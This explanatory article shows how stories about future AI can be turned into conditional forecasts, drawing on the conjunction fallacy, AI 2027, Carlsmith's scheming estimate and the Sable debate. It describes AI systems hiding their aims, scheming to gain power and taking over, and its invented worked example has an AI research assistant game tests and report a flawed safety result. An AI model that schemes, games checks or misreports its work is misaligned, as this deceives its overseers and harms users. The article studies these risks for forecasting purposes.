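# Turning stories about future AI into conditional forecasts

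## Stories, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how probable an outcome is if a stated condition holds. For example, "If it rains on Saturday, there is a 70% chance that the organisers will cancel the match." Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) more often feature stories in which an AI system deceives its makers, attacks them, or improves itself so quickly that nobody can keep up. Such a story follows one line of events, so a listener does not learn how likely those events are, or whether they would have ended differently if the developer had trained the system in another way. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, therefore use methods from forecasting, statistics and risk analysis to turn these stories into conditional forecasts.

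A *narrative scenario* describes the future as a single sequence of particular events. A well-known recent example is *AI 2027*, an account of superhuman AI that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe as one of many possible futures. A *forecast* gives a probability, or a range of probabilities, for a claim that events will show to be true or false. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome assuming that some condition holds. The condition is a *design condition* if it is a feature of how people build, train, deploy or govern an AI system and someone could have chosen it differently.

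Climate researchers make similar distinctions, because future warming depends on emissions that governments and companies have yet to decide on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses their work, describes a scenario in its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* as a "coherent, internally consistent and plausible description" of a possible future, and not a forecast. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that scenarios have no likelihoods attached. A climate projection is a conditional forecast. The World Bank explains that it depends on assumptions about emissions, and about the social and technical developments behind them, that may or may not come true. A government can use a projection to learn what a high-emissions path would lead to without first estimating how likely that path is.

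In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper from the research institute RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman observe that scenario planning lets policymakers rehearse hard choices but does not show which future is more likely. Crowds of forecasters supply probabilities, but only for very narrow questions.

### One sentence, stated three ways

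In many AI stories, the AI hides its aims until it can act. For example, by March 2031 the system has understood that its makers will retrain it if they learn what it wants. It passes every test they set. In November, with copies running in eleven data centres, it stops obeying. These events are easy to picture, but they are hard to assess because the story gives no probability and doesn't describe the training that produced such a system.

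An unconditional forecast of the same thing might be a 20% probability (an invented figure) that the most capable AI system on sale at the end of 2030 will have behaved well in training as a way of gaining power later. This leaves out the story's details and gives people a number to argue over. But the number is an average across futures in which the developer trained the system in different ways, each weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is.

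The conditional version gives a separate probability for each kind of training. The probability is 30% if the developer trains the system on tasks that last several days, and 10% if the developer keeps to tasks that last a few minutes (both figures are again invented). The length of the tasks is the design condition. A forecaster who thinks the two kinds of training are equally likely, and rules out any other kind, gets the earlier figure of 20% (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%), which is of little use to someone about to choose the training.

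*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) contains a real forecast of this type. It gives a probability of about 25% that an AI system will scheme, which means performing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later for itself or other AI systems. The estimate assumes that the system pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training, and is somewhat better than human level. It also assumes that developers have used baseline methods, in which the system first learns to predict large amounts of data, and then people's ratings of its behaviour steer further training on long, varied, real-world tasks.

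Some of those conditions describe how capable the system is, and a developer may not be able to avoid them without giving up the product. The training method, by contrast, is fully a design condition. Carlsmith adds that the risk might be lower if developers trained the system on shorter tasks, or if they gave it more intensive adversarial training (confronting it with situations meant to bring out bad behaviour) before it understands its own position. He indicates which way each change would probably move the risk, but doesn't estimate by how much. His claim is also hard to confirm or refute because, as he points out, a scheming system would behave well on the tests meant to expose it.

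Stating the condition also helps prevent false comparisons. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 essay that responds to Carlsmith's work, gives an estimate of about 15%. This can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 25% because the two figures have different conditions. According to a footnote in the essay, the 15% allows for whatever countermeasures people might take, whereas Carlsmith's figure assumes baseline training. The essay's figure also concerns a particular class of system, the first able to speed up safety research tenfold. Its author did become less worried, down from a guess of roughly 25% in 2022, but we can't tell how far the author and Carlsmith disagree until both estimate the same thing.

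### Conditional probability and the cost of detail

The probability of B given A is the probability of B once one sets aside every case in which A fails. In symbols, P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), for any A with a probability above zero. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the form that matters most for stories:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them, training leaves an AI system with an aim that its developer did not intend (A). In 10 of those 40, the system also conceals the aim during testing (B). Then P(A) is 40%, P(B given A) is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and P(A and B) is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. The overall probability of concealment is also 10%, because a system with no unintended aim has nothing to conceal. Multiplying P(A) by that figure instead of by P(B given A) would wrongly give 4%.

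As the story continues, the concealment lasts until the system controls its own servers in 4 of the 10 remaining futures, and in 1 of those 4 this happens in 2031. The story's probability has fallen from 40% to 10%, then 4%, then 1%. Each added detail lowers the probability unless it was certain to follow from everything before it, in which case the probability stays the same. A combination of events can never be more probable than any one of them. This is the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983) stress in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that it holds whether or not the events are independent.

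They also found that professionals break it. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland *and* that relations would be completely suspended that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although every future with both events is also a future with the suspension.

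Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely the two are together. If Russia had invaded Poland, a break in relations would have been quite probable, and that high P(B given A) seems to have raised people's estimates of the two together, with too little allowance for how improbable the invasion was. A listener can make the same mistake with an AI story in which each event follows convincingly from the last. But a story may also bring to mind a route to disaster that the listener had overlooked. The consistent response is then to raise the probability of the disaster itself, which must remain at least as high as that of the story.

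Scenario writers can choose to add detail knowing that it makes their scenario less likely to be true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in an interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that the team forced itself to name specific goals for its fictional AI systems. He recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He said vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis gives other people something to disagree with.

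### The most likely path and the median date

An author who wants to tell the most likely story has to decide what "most likely" means. The *mode* of a distribution is its most probable single value. The *median* is the value with half of the probability on either side, so an invention has a 50% chance of arriving by its median date. The two are equal when the distribution is symmetrical and has a single peak. Forecasts of arrival dates rarely have that shape, because the date cannot be in the past but may be decades away. The following distribution, with invented figures, has the typical long tail.

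| Year | Probability of arrival in that year | Probability of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 15% | 25% |
| 2030 | 10% | 35% |
| 2031 | 7% | 42% |
| 2032 | 5% | 47% |
| 2033 | 4% | 51% |
| 2034 | 3% | 54% |
| 2035 | 3% | 57% |
| Later (at most 3% in any one year) or never | 43% | |

The mode is 2029 and the median is 2033. A forecaster with these beliefs could truthfully call 2029 the most likely year and still think there is a 75% chance that the invention will come after 2029 or never.

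Confusing the mode with the median has led to misreported forecasts. The title year of *AI 2027* was close to its authors' mode, while *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the scenario, gives medians ranging from 2028 to 2035. When the authors later published new estimates, several newspapers compared the old mode with figures based on the new medians and reported the whole difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tries to correct this error. Kokotajlo's own median did move from 2028 to 2030 between April and November 2025, but that is a smaller change than a move from 2027 to 2030.

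The same problem arises with whole sequences of events. Lifland gives the example of an author who believes that each month brings a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. If the author writes month by month and always chooses the likelier option, the story will never include one. Over three years, if the months are independent, the uneventful path has a probability of 0.97 to the 36th power, or about 33%. That makes it by far the most likely single path, since a path with one extraordinary event in a particular month has a probability of about 1%. Yet the chance of at least one such event in the three years is about 67%, so the most likely path is calmer than the future the author expects. Lifland said that his team tried to avoid this and probably should have gone further, though each extraordinary event they added would also have given critics an improbable detail to attack.

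### Design conditions and decisions

Design conditions fall roughly into three kinds. Some concern the system's architecture and training, such as the length of the training tasks or whether the system must reason in notes that people can read. Others concern the developer's practices, such as which tests come before a release, what safeguards the product has, and who monitors its use. The rest concern public policy, such as a legal duty to screen customers or a government decision to slow development.

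Forecasters can easily leave their assumptions about policy unstated. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for government intervention. The team's supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters were assuming that they did not. The team now makes its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than including a guess about how much governments will slow progress.

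Conditional forecasts help people make decisions because comparing a forecast that assumes a condition with one that assumes its absence shows what changing the condition would be expected to do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With those abilities but also safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

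A minister who had seen only the 0.3% would have learned nothing about screening. That figure also depended on a wrong guess about when a model would match the virologists. The median respondent expected this to happen only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the comparison, they found that existing models had already done it. The conditional figures did not depend on that guess. However, the 0.4% combines the effects of a developer's practice (safeguards) and a public policy (screening), so readers can't tell how much each contributes.

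Conditional forecasts also reveal disagreements that are hidden when people give only a single probability. In *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B’) With New Conditional Pairs*, Metaculus announced a question format that asks how likely one event is if another happens and if it doesn't. The announcement pointed out that two people can give identical forecasts for two events but disagree about how the events are related. Suppose that two advisers both see a 50% chance that governments will require outside testing of AI systems, and both put the risk of a serious accident at 12% (invented figures). The first thinks the risk is 12% with or without the rule. The second thinks it is 4% with the rule and 20% without it, which also averages 12%. Their conditional forecasts show that only the second adviser expects the rule to reduce the risk.

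Working through both branches can also change the forecaster's mind. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first gives an event a 10% probability without much thought. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, and the probability of the original event if the related one does or does not happen. Weighting the two conditional probabilities by how likely each branch is gives 13%. Having a record of the three estimates matters more than the small revision, because a colleague can now challenge each estimate separately.

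The research organisation Ought says in its *Conditional Series* that every decision already involves an implicit conditional forecast, whether about the return on a share or the length of a commute from a new office. Ought also warns that it is hard to work out what causes what. Accidents might be rarer under a testing rule because the rule prevents them, or because the countries that adopt such rules already have more careful developers. Adopting the rule would reduce accidents only in the first case.

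## Why a vivid story about AI is not an analysis

When Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, brought up advanced AI in conversation, people usually responded first by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Yudkowsky argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that such stories are a bad place to start even if nobody believes them.

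### One line through the future

A storyteller's job is different from a forecaster's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has remarked that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning. Such an ending may be much more likely than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. A reader who knows about this distortion can try to allow for it.

Yudkowsky's main objection would still stand, because a novelist has to settle on one event at each point, even though the characters may not know what is coming. In his parody, the hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, a black discus with 45% and something else with 5%. This is hopeless as fiction, but a forecast has to spread probability in roughly that way.

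People then give all those choices a short label, such as "the *Matrix* scenario", and start to debate whether it will happen. Yudkowsky describes this as jumping to a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking one future out of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones (about 10³⁰) takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, four futures remain, and two more bits are enough to pick one. Nearly all of the evidence is therefore needed before anyone can sensibly ask about *The Matrix* in particular. The number 100 is only an illustration, but even a story with just 20 independent details, each as likely as not, has a probability of about one in a million.

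The story also affects which questions people ask. People with *The Matrix* in mind picture a long war against machines and ask who will win. They are less likely to ask what kind of AI it is or what its makers did at the outset. Yudkowsky says they overlook that "artificial intelligence" could mean many different kinds of mind and that the future depends on its initial conditions. A conditional forecast has to state both the kind of AI and the initial conditions.

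Yudkowsky says that people treat fiction as if it were history. They bring up the nuclear war that a very smart AI caused in *The Terminator* as if it were a war in another country. He caught himself doing it too. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, and Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that the character's weakness was evidence only of what Vinge had chosen to write.

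Yudkowsky was criticising the use of films and novels, and part of his argument does not apply to a scenario like *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* was an attempt to describe a future its authors considered likely, and it was published alongside quantitative models, so readers can at least treat it as evidence of what those authors expect. But they still had to choose one event after another, apart from a fork that leads to two endings, and people now use the title to refer to all of those events together.

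### Predicting one bridge instead of all bridges

Yudkowsky developed the point about initial conditions in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. The question "What will AIs do?" therefore covers too many systems to have an answer. He compares it to the result in computer science that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether that program multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand.

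Civil engineers do the same when they say that a bridge will carry vehicles of up to 30 tons. They choose the initial conditions by designing one particular bridge, so they don't have to know whether an arbitrary structure would carry that weight. Because they allow a safety margin, they also don't need to know the exact load at which the bridge would collapse. Yudkowsky contrasts them with alchemists, who expected certain reagents to turn lead into gold but could not explain how much lead would make how much gold, or why the reaction wouldn't run the other way. He writes that people don't instinctively distinguish "rigorous understanding" from "good storytelling".

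This is a reason for forecasters to ask about a system with a specific training method and safeguards rather than about AI in general. Forecasting also has an equivalent of the safety margin, since a developer may only need to know that a probability is below some limit.

But the comparison with bridges makes AI systems seem more predictable than they are. Engineers can calculate the load on a beam from well-tested laws, whereas AI developers choose the data and training method and then have to find out what the system does. Yudkowsky foresaw this problem. In one of his routes to catastrophe, researchers accumulate algorithms that work, without deeply understanding the result, and assume it will be friendly. So we can use the bridge argument to identify which question to ask, but we may not be able to answer it. The argument is also an equally strong objection to comforting and frightening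 stories about AI.

### What detail and imagination do to estimates

A good story can distort people's judgement of probability. In the Istanbul experiment described earlier, forecasters gave a higher probability to an invasion followed by a diplomatic break than to the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in many other settings. Of 142 undergraduates told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Experts made the error too. When 103 physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% placed a typical symptom combined with an unusual one above the unusual symptom alone.

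In another experiment, students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood in North America drowning more than 1,000 people the following year. Other students gave 3.1% to an earthquake in California causing such a flood. In a separate experiment, the forecasters in Istanbul gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, or 0.36% when the question also included a dramatic rise in prices. This gap was smaller than the one for the diplomatic break. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that a fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices, so mentioning them adds less. If so, a story influences people most when it supplies a cause they would not have thought of, as stories about AI often do.

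They also warned that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A listener may therefore overestimate the chance that an AI system's plan to seize power will succeed, or that a developer's plan to prevent it will.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring out the error, and they note that the results don't show how common it is in general. The results also don't show which of two conflicting estimates is wrong. The error also depends on how the question is worded. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. This fell to 25% when the question asked about how many men out of 100, and to 11%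 when students also had to estimate first how many of the 100 were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such biases are not really biases. Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that people's judgements of frequency show large, systematic errors too. Even so, someone assessing an AI story would do well to picture 100 futures and count those in which each step happens.

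Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record. Asking students to also explain the imagined event made no difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

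Unlike elections and football seasons, though, an AI takeover is unfamiliar, and people may underestimate a danger they have never been able to picture. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites research on people who refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, possibly because they can't conceive of floods worse than those they have lived through. A vivid story could bring such a person's low estimate closer to the truth, but it would raise an estimate that was already too high by just as much.

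The closest thing to a test of AI scenario writing is a study by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years recording political experts' predictions. He had experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, a technique that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. According to an account of the study at Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada's possible futures totaled 158% on average. They had also raised the probabilities of events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

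When Tetlock asked experts to imagine detailed scenarios for Canada and Japan, they gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The worst affected were open-minded experts who specialised in the country concerned. Experts with one big theory did better because they dismissed the odd possibilities. The people who write and discuss AI scenarios often resemble the worst-affected group, since they are specialists who pride themselves on considering unusual futures. Nobody can yet compare a forecast of an AI takeover with the outcome, as Tetlock could with his experts' forecasts, but anyone can check whether the probabilities add up. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament taught some participants to develop scenarios while making sure that the probabilities of all the options came to 100%. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes this training as a rare case in which teaching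 people about their biases improved their judgement.

### The dispute over Sable

Yudkowsky later wrote a long story about AI himself, with Nate Soares. It is one of the three parts of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and tells how a fictional AI called Sable defeats humanity. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with aims very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

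Most of the 2007 argument applies to Sable. The story follows a single course of events, and the name invites readers to debate whether Sable could happen. The story also doesn't show how a system with different training would have behaved. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to this last point, because they hold that a mature AI's preferences would almost certainly conflict with ours "no matter how it was trained". If that is true, many different beginnings lead to the same end, and the story's choice of beginning matters little. But their claim covers every course of events, so a story that follows only one can't establish it.

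Readers disagree about how much of the argument rests on the story. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they think the book uses parables and metaphors in place of evidence throughout. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and they begin by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They point out that the chapter on why AI would have the wrong aims includes about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems.

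S.K., a commenter who answered the essay passage by passage, reads the Sable chapters as one example of how a superintelligent AI might win. It could equally choose another strategy, such as the one in *AI 2027*. On this reading, the earlier chapters argue that such an AI would have dangerous aims and would prevail. The book's argument would then depend little on whether any particular step in Sable's plan is convincing.

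Barnett and his co-authors also consider the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares give in an online appendix, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that became extremely flattering after an update. They reply that this behaviour is rare and recognisably human. They add that the theory would most naturally predict that AI would plot to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it doing so. This argument is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory can't be tested. If the rarity of such plots counts against the theory, then it does make a prediction, and the complaint is really that Yudkowsky and Soares won't accept the result.

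S.K. replies that no known model could yet survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. That is reasonable, but it means the most informative observation might come too late to be useful. To make progress, the two sides would have to agree beforehand to look for some behaviour in weaker systems that only one of them expects.

One part of the exchange contains the mistake that Yudkowsky described in 2007. Barnett and his co-authors argue that developers make AI safer by releasing a version, finding its faults and correcting them, citing the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5. S.K. answers with the history of OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, which goes from one version to the next without noticing that its AI has acquired the wrong aims. This shows at most that repeated testing could miss the problem. It can't show how often that would happen, because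 the scenario's writers chose the outcome. S.K.'s footnote is more informative because it gives a design condition and the direction of its effect. It quotes the same writers as accepting that if the AI still reasoned mainly in readable English, people would notice the problem much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

A parable can even lead a reader to the opposite of the intended conclusion. In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader recalls a tale from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which a king threatens to kill any alchemist who fails to make gold, along with the alchemist's whole village. The reader took the gold to stand for a godlike AI that can't be made, and the threat to stand for the bankruptcy awaiting AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for an AI with the right aims, and the king for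 an AI that kills everyone. The post concludes that narratives may help people understand evidence but are not evidence themselves. A commenter objected that the post gives no neutral standard for what counts as evidence, and that governments must decide what to do about AI even when the evidence is poor.

### Using a story to test a plan

Stories are more likely to be useful when people write them to test a plan. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, challenges anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing.

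Here, having to choose one definite event after another is an advantage. A person can defend a policy in general terms without noticing that a step is missing, but someone writing a scenario has to describe what happens at that step. For example, many strategies aim for the United States to beat China to human-level AI. The project quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the United States would do in the year or so before China caught up. It might sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth, but a strategy that ends with winning the race doesn't specify which.

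A vivid story can also overlook the incentives of the actors in it. An author who proposes an international agreement on AI safety may forget that the countries signing it would otherwise be racing each other and will probably look for ways out of the agreement. One reader objected that political leaders often act from pride or on a whim. The project partly allows for this. Actors in a story may fail to pursue their interests, for instance through ignorance or poor coordination, but the writer should explain why. The project also runs exercises in which each participant plays one actor and pursues that actor's goals, so that no single author has to do this for everyone.

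The project's writers found a flaw in their own draft scenario this way. They had the United States and China agree to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that each side would need to verify that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for this did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. This also changed which policies they considered most urgent. They could see the gap in their plan without knowing how likely a pause was.

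Some of the other examples depend on which future the writer has in mind. Suppose an American company is speeding up its research fifty-fold with an AI it doesn't fully trust, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues, but stopping would give up its lead. The project doubts that a law making developers liable for harm would help much at that point, but it accepts that liability could work where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, or as one part of a larger package. A legislator choosing between these views would need to know how likely each future is, and the scenario doesn't give those probabilities.

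The project admits that scenarios take longer to read than a list of principles. Readers also can't tell which parts the author is sure of, or which details matter to the outcome, because it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". As a result, they may argue over trivia. Writing in detail can also make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they treated briefly. The project thinks the greatest risk is that authors become attached to one scenario, and it cites the tendency to judge easily imagined events as more likely. Its remedies include notes on the authors' confidence, outside reviewers, and several scenarios with different starting points. Tetlock's results suggest that writing several scenarios will not help unless the authors also check that their probabilities add up.

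The project treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement for a policy, much as a city asks firms bidding for a construction contract to submit a blueprint. A firm without a blueprint should not get the contract, but a blueprint does not prove that the building will stand. A failure story can be more decisive, because one coherent story in which a plan fails is enough to refute the claim that it will work whatever happens.

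You can't tell from either kind of story how often the plan would work. A story might describe two governments that agree to pause AI development and a company that carries on in a data centre the inspectors don't know about. The gap in the agreement is real, but its author could write the same story whether such a data centre would exist in 2% of futures or in 60% (both figures are invented). The governments need to know which figure is closer to the truth before they decide how much to spend on inspections.

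## Rewriting a story as claims that can be tested

To turn a story into conditional forecasts, an analyst first decides which outcome matters and lists the events that lead to it. The analyst then discards every event that the outcome doesn't need, identifies the story's starting conditions, and marks the ones that someone could have chosen differently. Finally, the analyst turns what remains into questions that events will settle. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a similar method that begins with broader material. Its users break scenarios into driving forces, look for signals of each force, and turn the signals into questions. If a question resolves in a way that surprises them, they revise the scenarios.

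The following story and all its figures are invented. A company trains an AI research assistant by rewarding it whenever its results pass a set of automatic tests. The assistant learns to make results look right, whether or not they are. In September 2027 the company's head of safety resigns. In October the assistant examines the company's next model and reports that the model never deletes a user's files without permission. The experiment was flawed, but two reviewers read the report and approve it. A rival then announces a launch, so the company releases its model two weeks early, on 10 January 2028. By April the model has wiped the files of thousands of users.

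### From events to essential steps

The analyst has to state the outcome first, because it determines which events matter. A suitable outcome is that someone finds a serious defect in the model within 12 months of its release. This covers the many faults that a flawed safety result could hide, whereas "Thousands of users lose their files by April" covers only one. "AI causes harm" would be too broad, since it would include accidents at companies with no research assistant.

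The next task is to remove each event in turn, changing as little else as possible, and ask whether the outcome would still follow. If it would not, the event is an *essential step*.

| Event | What happens without it | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant learns to make results look right | It runs a sound experiment, and the company fixes the fault | Yes |
| The head of safety resigns | The reviewers still approve the report | No |
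| The assistant reports a flawed safety result | The company learns of the fault before release | Yes |
| The reviewers approve the report | They reject it, and staff repeat the experiment | Yes |
| A rival announces a launch | The company releases the same model two weeks later | No |
| The company releases the model | No user ever runs it | Yes |

Some of these answers are open to dispute. If staff would have used the extra two weeks to repeat the experiment, the rival's launch was essential after all. The analyst should write down what replaces each deleted event so that a colleague can object to it. The method also fails when either of two events would have been enough to cause the outcome. If the assistant had produced two flawed reports, and either would have satisfied the company, deleting either one alone would not change the outcome, and the analyst would wrongly discard both. The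 analyst should therefore delete such events together as well as one at a time.

The outcome can happen without the steps that are essential to this story. A company could release a defective model without any research assistant, so the probability of the outcome has to include other routes as well as this one.

The analyst can now describe the remaining steps more loosely. They can keep the claim that nobody at the company found the flaw before release, and drop the details that there were two reviewers and that they read the report in October. By the conjunction rule, the looser claim is at least as probable as the detailed one.

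Forecasters can also add events instead of deleting them. Participants in the workshop described in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* wrote five-stage scenarios ending in artificial superintelligence. In groups of three, they then discussed how their own forecasts would change if they saw someone's scenario come true up to a given stage. If a stage wouldn't change anyone's forecast, the story probably doesn't need it.

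### Starting conditions and the choice to audit

The only starting condition the story states is that the company rewards passed tests. To find the others, the analyst can take each essential step and ask what could have prevented it if everything before it had happened the same way. The reviewers would have caught the flaw if they had repeated the experiment, so the story assumes that they only read reports. The assistant would have gained nothing by making bad results look right if the tests had caught every bad result, so the story assumes that the tests missed some. Outside testers might have found the fault before release, so the story assumes that there were none or that they missed it.

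The least obvious condition is that the new model already had a fault, which the assistant hid but did not create. At a company whose models rarely have serious faults, an assistant with the same bad habit would do much less damage.

The company chose what to reward, whether to hire outside testers and how to check the assistant's work. These choices are design conditions. The fault is not one because nobody chose it, although decisions about training may have made it more likely. The worked example uses one design condition, whether staff re-run a random sample of the assistant's results. The release is "audited" if they do and "not audited" if they don't. The aim is to compare the probability of a serious defect in the two cases.

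The sample has to be random because staff who pick results themselves may choose the ones that are quick to repeat. A small sample can still miss flaws. Suppose the assistant produces 200 results and staff re-run 20. If 20 of the 200 are flawed, the sample will include at least one of them about 89% of the time. If only one is flawed, the sample will include it 10% of the time. This kind of audit is therefore much more likely to expose a habit, like the one the assistant has in the story, than a single mistake.

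### Wording that settles the answer

Tetlock suggested a "clairvoyance test" for forecasting questions, which asks whether someone who could see the future could give a definite answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the test, along with defining every term and naming an authoritative source. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* improves one question in stages. "Will Congress do a good job?" becomes a question about whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026, and the final version names the newspaper poll tracker that will supply the figure.

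The same changes turn the claims in the worked example into resolvable questions. The auditor, the researchers and the register are fictional, like the company.

| Part of the story | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Design condition | Does the company check its AI's work properly? | Between 1 July and 31 December 2027 (UTC), will staff re-run a random sample of at least 10% of the assistant's results, according to the outside auditor's report? |
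| The assistant makes results look right | Is the assistant misaligned? | In a trial of 200 tasks that outside researchers publish by 31 December 2027, will at least 20 of the assistant's results pass the company's tests but fail checks it has never seen? |
| Nobody finds the flaw | Is the company's oversight adequate? | By 30 June 2028, will outside researchers report that they repeated an experiment from the model's published safety report and got the opposite result? |
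| Outcome | Will the model turn out to be dangerous? | Within 12 months of release, will the national register of AI incidents list a fault in the model that has cost users at least $1 million in total? |

The first and last rows form a conditional pair, a Metaculus format in which forecasters estimate how likely an outcome is if a condition is met and if it isn't. The audit question is the parent, and the defect question is the child.

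Small gaps in wording have caused disputes. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something, and an arbiter had to decide. Unclear wording also makes forecasts less accurate. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a prediction market on Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation did not meet the criteria. The traders had followed the news correctly but misjudged how the rules would apply.

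A question that doesn't name the source that will settle it has a similar weakness. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) leaves out a market on the ranking of AI models because well-known leaderboards can disagree on the same day, so the answer would have depended on which one the market's operator picked.

A precise question can still count events it wasn't meant to cover. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of asking whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. If the United States took over Ford to protect car manufacturing, the answer would technically be yes, because Ford had a division researching self-driving cars. The question in the worked example specifies a fault in the model because a fire at a data centre could also cost users $1 million.

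The same guide warns about questions whose answers depend on something trivial. A forecast of when AI would master the game *Angry Birds* depended mostly on whether anyone would work on it. The question about the defect could likewise depend on how quickly officials update the register. A fallback helps, such as accepting reports from two named news agencies if the register is more than three months behind. The question also should not rely only on the company to report faults, because audited companies may be more open about their failures, which would make audits seem to cause defects.

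### Replacing "misaligned" with something observable

People call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on the clairvoyance test, because it is unclear how to define such a goal or distinguish it from other goals. Metaculus advises replacing questions like this with several specific ones.

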